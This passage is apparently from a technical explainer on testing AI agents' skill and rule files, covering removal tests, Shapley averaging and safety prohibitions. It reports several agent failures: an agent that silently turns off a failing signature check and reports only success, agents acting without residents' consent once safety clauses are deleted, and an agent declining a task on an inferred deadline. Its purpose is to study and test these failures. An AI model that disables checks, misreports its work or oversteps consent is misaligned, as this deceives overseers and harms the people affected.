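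| The `~KM` format | Uses it | Stops using it | The agent depends on the text, and the owner can edit the format |
| "Put the newest release at the bottom" | Puts it at the top | No change | The text has no visible effect, and a reader would predict wrongly |
| "Never publish without the owner's approval" | Never does so | Sometimes does so | The prohibition works |
| "Never publish without the owner's approval" | Never does so | No change | The prohibition is idle in these tasks, but may matter in others |
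| "If the signature check fails, turn it off" | Turns it off and reports only a successful release | Stops and asks for help | The agent silently follows a harmful step |
| Nothing about old releases | Deletes them | Still deletes them | The behavior comes from the model, the task, the repository or the harness |
| Nothing about old releases | Deletes them | Stops, once a certain file is gone | That file has an effect its text does not mention |

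A reader can easily find the harmful step by reading the skill, but would struggle to find it from the agent's reports. A test can miss it too, because the agent turns off the signature check only when the check fails. Giampieri gave Cortex three harmful rules, and the agent had all three in its context. But Cortex tested them mostly on tasks that the agent already failed, where a harmful rule could do little to worsen the result. One rule did make the agent fail a task it had passed without the rule, but Cortex's scoring script still returned no decision.

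Reading the store is least useful for explaining behavior that no file mentions. If the agent deletes old releases even with an empty store, the owner can't stop it by deleting text. The behavior may also be an indirect effect of text that doesn't mention it, as when general advice on news writing changed how models wrote sums of money.

### Prohibitions that look idle

A prohibition can easily look useless if nothing has triggered it. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) tested this in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* with twelve skills for simulated devices. For example, a skill for streaming from a living-room camera might include technical tips and a rule that every affected resident must consent.

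For each of four models, an automated procedure tried deleting each clause of a skill. It kept the deletion if the agent's completion rate on tasks it had permission to do stayed within a margin of 10 percentage points. This removed 94.5% to 97.9% of the clauses, depending on the model, and left 31 of the 48 shortened skills with no clauses.

Zhan and colleagues then requested the same actions with one fact changed, such as a resident's consent. The table shows how many of each model's 108 runs ended in a forbidden action.

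| Model | Full skill | Shortened skill | Shortened skill with its conditions restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 | 108 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2 | 56 | 1 |

Restoring the conditions prevented most of the forbidden actions, so the agents' restraint depended on that text. The tests on permitted tasks could not have shown this, because consent was never missing in them. To test the approval rule in the publishing skill, the owner would need a task in which approval is missing but the agent can still publish.

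Gemma carried out forbidden actions in a third of the runs with the full skill, even though the conditions were in its prompt. A software check blocked every forbidden action for all models, but GPT-5.6 Sol then completed too few permitted tasks to meet the study's standard.

### Files that overlap

Removing one file at a time gives misleading results when two files contain the same instruction. Suppose a second skill, for code review, also includes a step to run the tests. The agent runs them in 95% of releases with both skills, 94% with either one alone and 40% with neither. Removing one skill lowers the rate by 1 point, so each looks nearly useless, but removing both lowers it by 55 points.

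Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, divides those 55 points between the skills. The tester imagines adding the skills one at a time and credits each skill with the increase that follows. This credit depends on the order, so the tester averages each skill's credit over all possible orders.

| Order | Credit to the publishing skill | Credit to the review skill |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing skill first | 94 − 40 = 54 | 95 − 94 = 1 |
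| Review skill first | 95 − 94 = 1 | 94 − 40 = 54 |
| Average | 27.5 | 27.5 |

In general, if V(S) is the success rate with a set of files S, the Shapley value of file i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(Sᵢ with i added) − V(Sᵢ)],

where Sᵢ is the set of files that come before i in the order.

Deleting one skill lowers the success rate by only 1 point, even though the skill's value is 27.5, and deleting both lowers it by 55. The value would also be 27.5 if the skills worked only together, with a success rate of 40% for neither or either one alone and 95% for both. Deleting either skill would then lower the rate by 55 points. With only two files, the four success rates are more informative than the average.

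A tester would need about 8,000 pairs of runs to reliably detect the 1-point drop from 95% to 94%. This figure comes from the power formula given earlier and assumes that the paired runs are independent.

Exact averaging requires a test of every combination of files. Ten files have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and 20 tasks with five runs each would bring the total to 102,400 runs. Testers therefore sample some of the orders. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, work through the cost for a single skill with 50 parts. Each order needs 51 versions of the skill, from empty to complete. With 10 orders, 40 tasks and two ways of removing a part (deleting it or replacing it with filler of equal length), the test takes

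2 × 10 × 51 × 40 = 40,800 runs.

They reduce this by using 8 tasks per order and by stopping once a partial skill scores about as well as the complete one. By their formula, the same example then takes about 1,860 runs. They also avoid versions that make no sense, such as one that refers to a deleted script.

Li, Liu and colleagues tried the method on four machine-written skills with GPT-5.5. In a spreadsheet skill with 49 parts, the content raised the score by 50.0 points, and the Shapley values added up to 47.9. They count this close match as evidence that the values are accurate. But the method makes the credits within each order add up to roughly the whole gain, so the totals would match even if it gave credit to the wrong parts. The effects of removing one part at a time added up to −50.0 points, but that total is very uncertain, with an interval from −150 to +50.

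Two other results are better evidence for the method. For one matched pair of instructions in the spreadsheet skill, removing either one barely changed the score, but removing both clearly lowered it. A model also used the Shapley values to shorten all four skills, to an average of 69% of their original length. Scores fell by 1.3 points on average, with no significant change for any skill, though the interval for one skill included a loss of 14.5 points.

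*SkillShapley* (2026) applies the averaging to the steps of SkillsBench skills. It always keeps each skill's name and description so the agent can still find the skill.

Instruction files pose the same problem on a larger scale. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Chakrabarti argues that safely deleting instructions that may overlap requires testing every subset, which for 39 instructions means about 550 billion combinations. That is the worst case, since a maintainer who reads the file can see which instructions overlap and test those together.

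### How maintainers use removal tests

Cortex, the tool from Giampieri's study, tests skills and rules before deleting them. It removes one at a time and runs each relevant task three times with the text and three times without it. It keeps the text if removing it leads to at least two fewer successful runs overall, if any one task passes at least two fewer times, or if a task that always passed with the text fails even once without it. Cortex also keeps any text that never loaded during the test, because a skill for a rare situation looks useless until that situation arises.

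If Cortex deletes a file, it does so before testing the next one, which gives some protection against overlap. In the example with two skills, Cortex might delete the publishing skill because the review skill covers the same step. It would then test the review skill on its own, find a large drop and keep that skill.

Giampieri tested Cortex with Haiku 4.5 on eight skills and rules whose correct treatment was known. Cortex kept the four useful ones, and removing any one of them reduced the number of successful runs by at least nine. It handled only two of the four planted ones as expected, deleting a useless skill and skipping one that no task could load. It kept another useless skill because of chance failures, and it never tested a skill that the agent never opened.

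With Sonnet 5 as the agent, Cortex marked two of the four useful files, the money rule and a checklist for writing exporters, as removable. The result for the money rule is convincing, because Sonnet 5 passed every new money task without it. The result for the checklist is less clear, because the checklist raised success on new exporter tasks by 11.1 points, with an interval from −11.1 to +38.9.

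In 72 of the 300 removal runs with Sonnet 5, the agent still read the text of a removed skill or rule through the repository's version control. This probably doesn't explain why the two files looked removable, since agents that read the removed text passed less often (28 of 35 runs) than the others (110 of 115).

*SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses removal tests to improve a store as well as to shrink it. Its software finds up to three short skills for each task and puts them in the prompt. It then reruns the task, leaving out one of these skills at a time. GPT-5.4 reads the results, marks each skill to keep, rewrite or remove, and proposes new skills. The software tries the edited stores on separate tasks and picks one based on usefulness, variety and how widely the agent's tasks draw on the skills. The table shows success rates with Qwen2.5-7B after ten rounds.

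| Edits allowed | ALFWorld household tasks | WebShop shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Add | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| Add and remove | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Add and rewrite | 53.5% | 37.6% |
| Add, rewrite and remove | 59.0% | 38.4% |

Removing skills from a store that could otherwise only grow added only about two successes on the 134 ALFWorld tasks. Rewriting skills helped more, which suggests that many poorly performing skills contained something worth keeping. Hu, Chu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

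Choosing stores only by usefulness, as measured by the removal tests, gave only 45.8% on ALFWorld. Overlap may be part of the reason, because two skills with the same advice each look useless when the other is present. The test reruns also leave the removed skill's place in the prompt empty, whereas after a real deletion the search could fill it with the next-best skill.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied rules that may no longer be needed, in a personal repository that three AI tools edited every day. The repository's rules and skills grew from about 4,900 to 15,100 words over six weeks in autumn 2026. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures, fixed 23 of them by adding or editing a written rule, and replayed five of the 118 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The replays used two copies of the repository for each failure, one from just before the fix and one that added only the fix. The table shows how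 often the failure happened again.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated skill counts in documents | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erasing unsaved notes with a git command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
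| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests that lessons can remain after the failures that prompted them have stopped happening, but the evidence is thin. Only the test of the reversed decision removed a written rule and gave the agent an occasion to break it. A written ban on the dash remained in both copies, and no agent tried the dangerous git command. Three runs are also too few, since a failure that still happened in a third of runs would be absent from all three about 30% of the time. The original mistakes involved other models, so a newer model is not the only possible reason they did not recur.

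The last row shows how one file can hide the effect of another. A separate skill tells the agent to put off minor work when a deadline is near. The replays used an old copy of the repository, but Sonnet 5.5 read the current date from the computer, concluded that deadlines were close and declined the task every time, so the rule about time estimates went untested. The older Sonnet 4.5 attempted the task and overestimated the time in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

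### Reading or testing

Supporters of readable skills point out that a person can inspect every instruction, including those for situations that no test covers. In Zhan and colleagues' study, human readers identified the safety conditions in each skill, while the automated procedure deleted most of them as unnecessary. Reading also takes far fewer resources than thousands of runs, and a harmful instruction may be worth deleting even if the agent has never followed it.

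Notes on why each instruction was added can make a skill store more useful to read. In an experiment by Chakrabarti, a model maintained a list of instructions over 51 rounds. The list ended up 211% longer than the reference list without such notes and 1.4% longer with them. Agents did equally well with either list, meeting 44% of the hidden requirements. But a newer model may no longer need a rule, even if a note explains why someone added it.

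Testing is useful because the text alone doesn't show what influences the agent. An observer who compared skills with the models' written reasoning did little better than chance at telling whether the models depended on them. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills, Zhang (2026) argues that even pairing runs on the same task is not enough if the tester counts only tasks where the agent happened to use the skill. This caution applies to Cortex, which scores only tasks where the text entered the context.

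Li, Liu and colleagues compared ways of ranking the parts of each skill by importance. They deleted parts from the bottom of each ranking upward and measured how well the agent kept its score. The Shapley ranking did best, followed by ranking by single removals, GPT-5.5's judgment from reading the parts, and a random order. On the study's scale, the Shapley ranking beat GPT-5.5's by 0.049 and the random one by 0.082. Reading therefore gave some useful information about which parts mattered, but less than the tests did.

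The two sides disagree less than it seems, because reading and testing have different limits. Reading the files can reveal instructions for rare situations but not whether the agent will follow them, while a test shows influence only in the situations it includes. A supervisor can read the files to choose tests, looking for prohibitions, duplicated instructions and steps that could do harm.

| Evidence | Claim about the store it can support | Claim it cannot support |
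|---|---|---|
| Reading the files | The store does or does not contain an instruction | The agent follows the instruction |
| Comparing logs with the files | The files predict the agent's actions on these tasks | The files cause those actions |
| Removing one file | The agent does or does not need this file while the others remain | The file's content has no influence |
| Removing overlapping files together | The agent needs at least one of them | Each file matters by itself |
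| Substituting unrelated text of equal length | The relevant content matters | A particular instruction matters |
| Changing one arbitrary detail | The agent takes that detail from the file | The agent follows the rest of the file |
| Giving the agent a chance to break a prohibition | The prohibition works in that situation | The prohibition works everywhere |

Success rates alone are not enough for most of these tests, since an agent's actions can change while its success rate stays the same.

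### When the model or harness changes

Each of these results applies to one combination of model, harness and store. Two of Giampieri's four useful files looked removable after the switch from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5. An upgrade can also change which text suits the agent. In the *SkillBrew* study, GPT-4o succeeded on 46.4% of household tasks without a store, 78.4% with a store built for a much smaller Qwen model, and 88.1% with one built for GPT-4o itself. The software discards its saved test results whenever the model or its prompt template changes.

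A change in how the harness delivers the text can matter just as much. In one of Giampieri's tests, the harness listed the exporter checklist as a skill only when the agent worked on matching files, and Haiku 4.5 passed 70% of the exporter tasks. When Giampieri removed this restriction, the harness listed the same skill on every turn, but the agent never opened it and passed none of the tasks. Someone who read the checklist would have seen the same instructions in both cases.

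Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model led to each rule and setting a date to test the rule again. The 30 replays with Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, an owner could afford to run each replay far more than three times after an upgrade.
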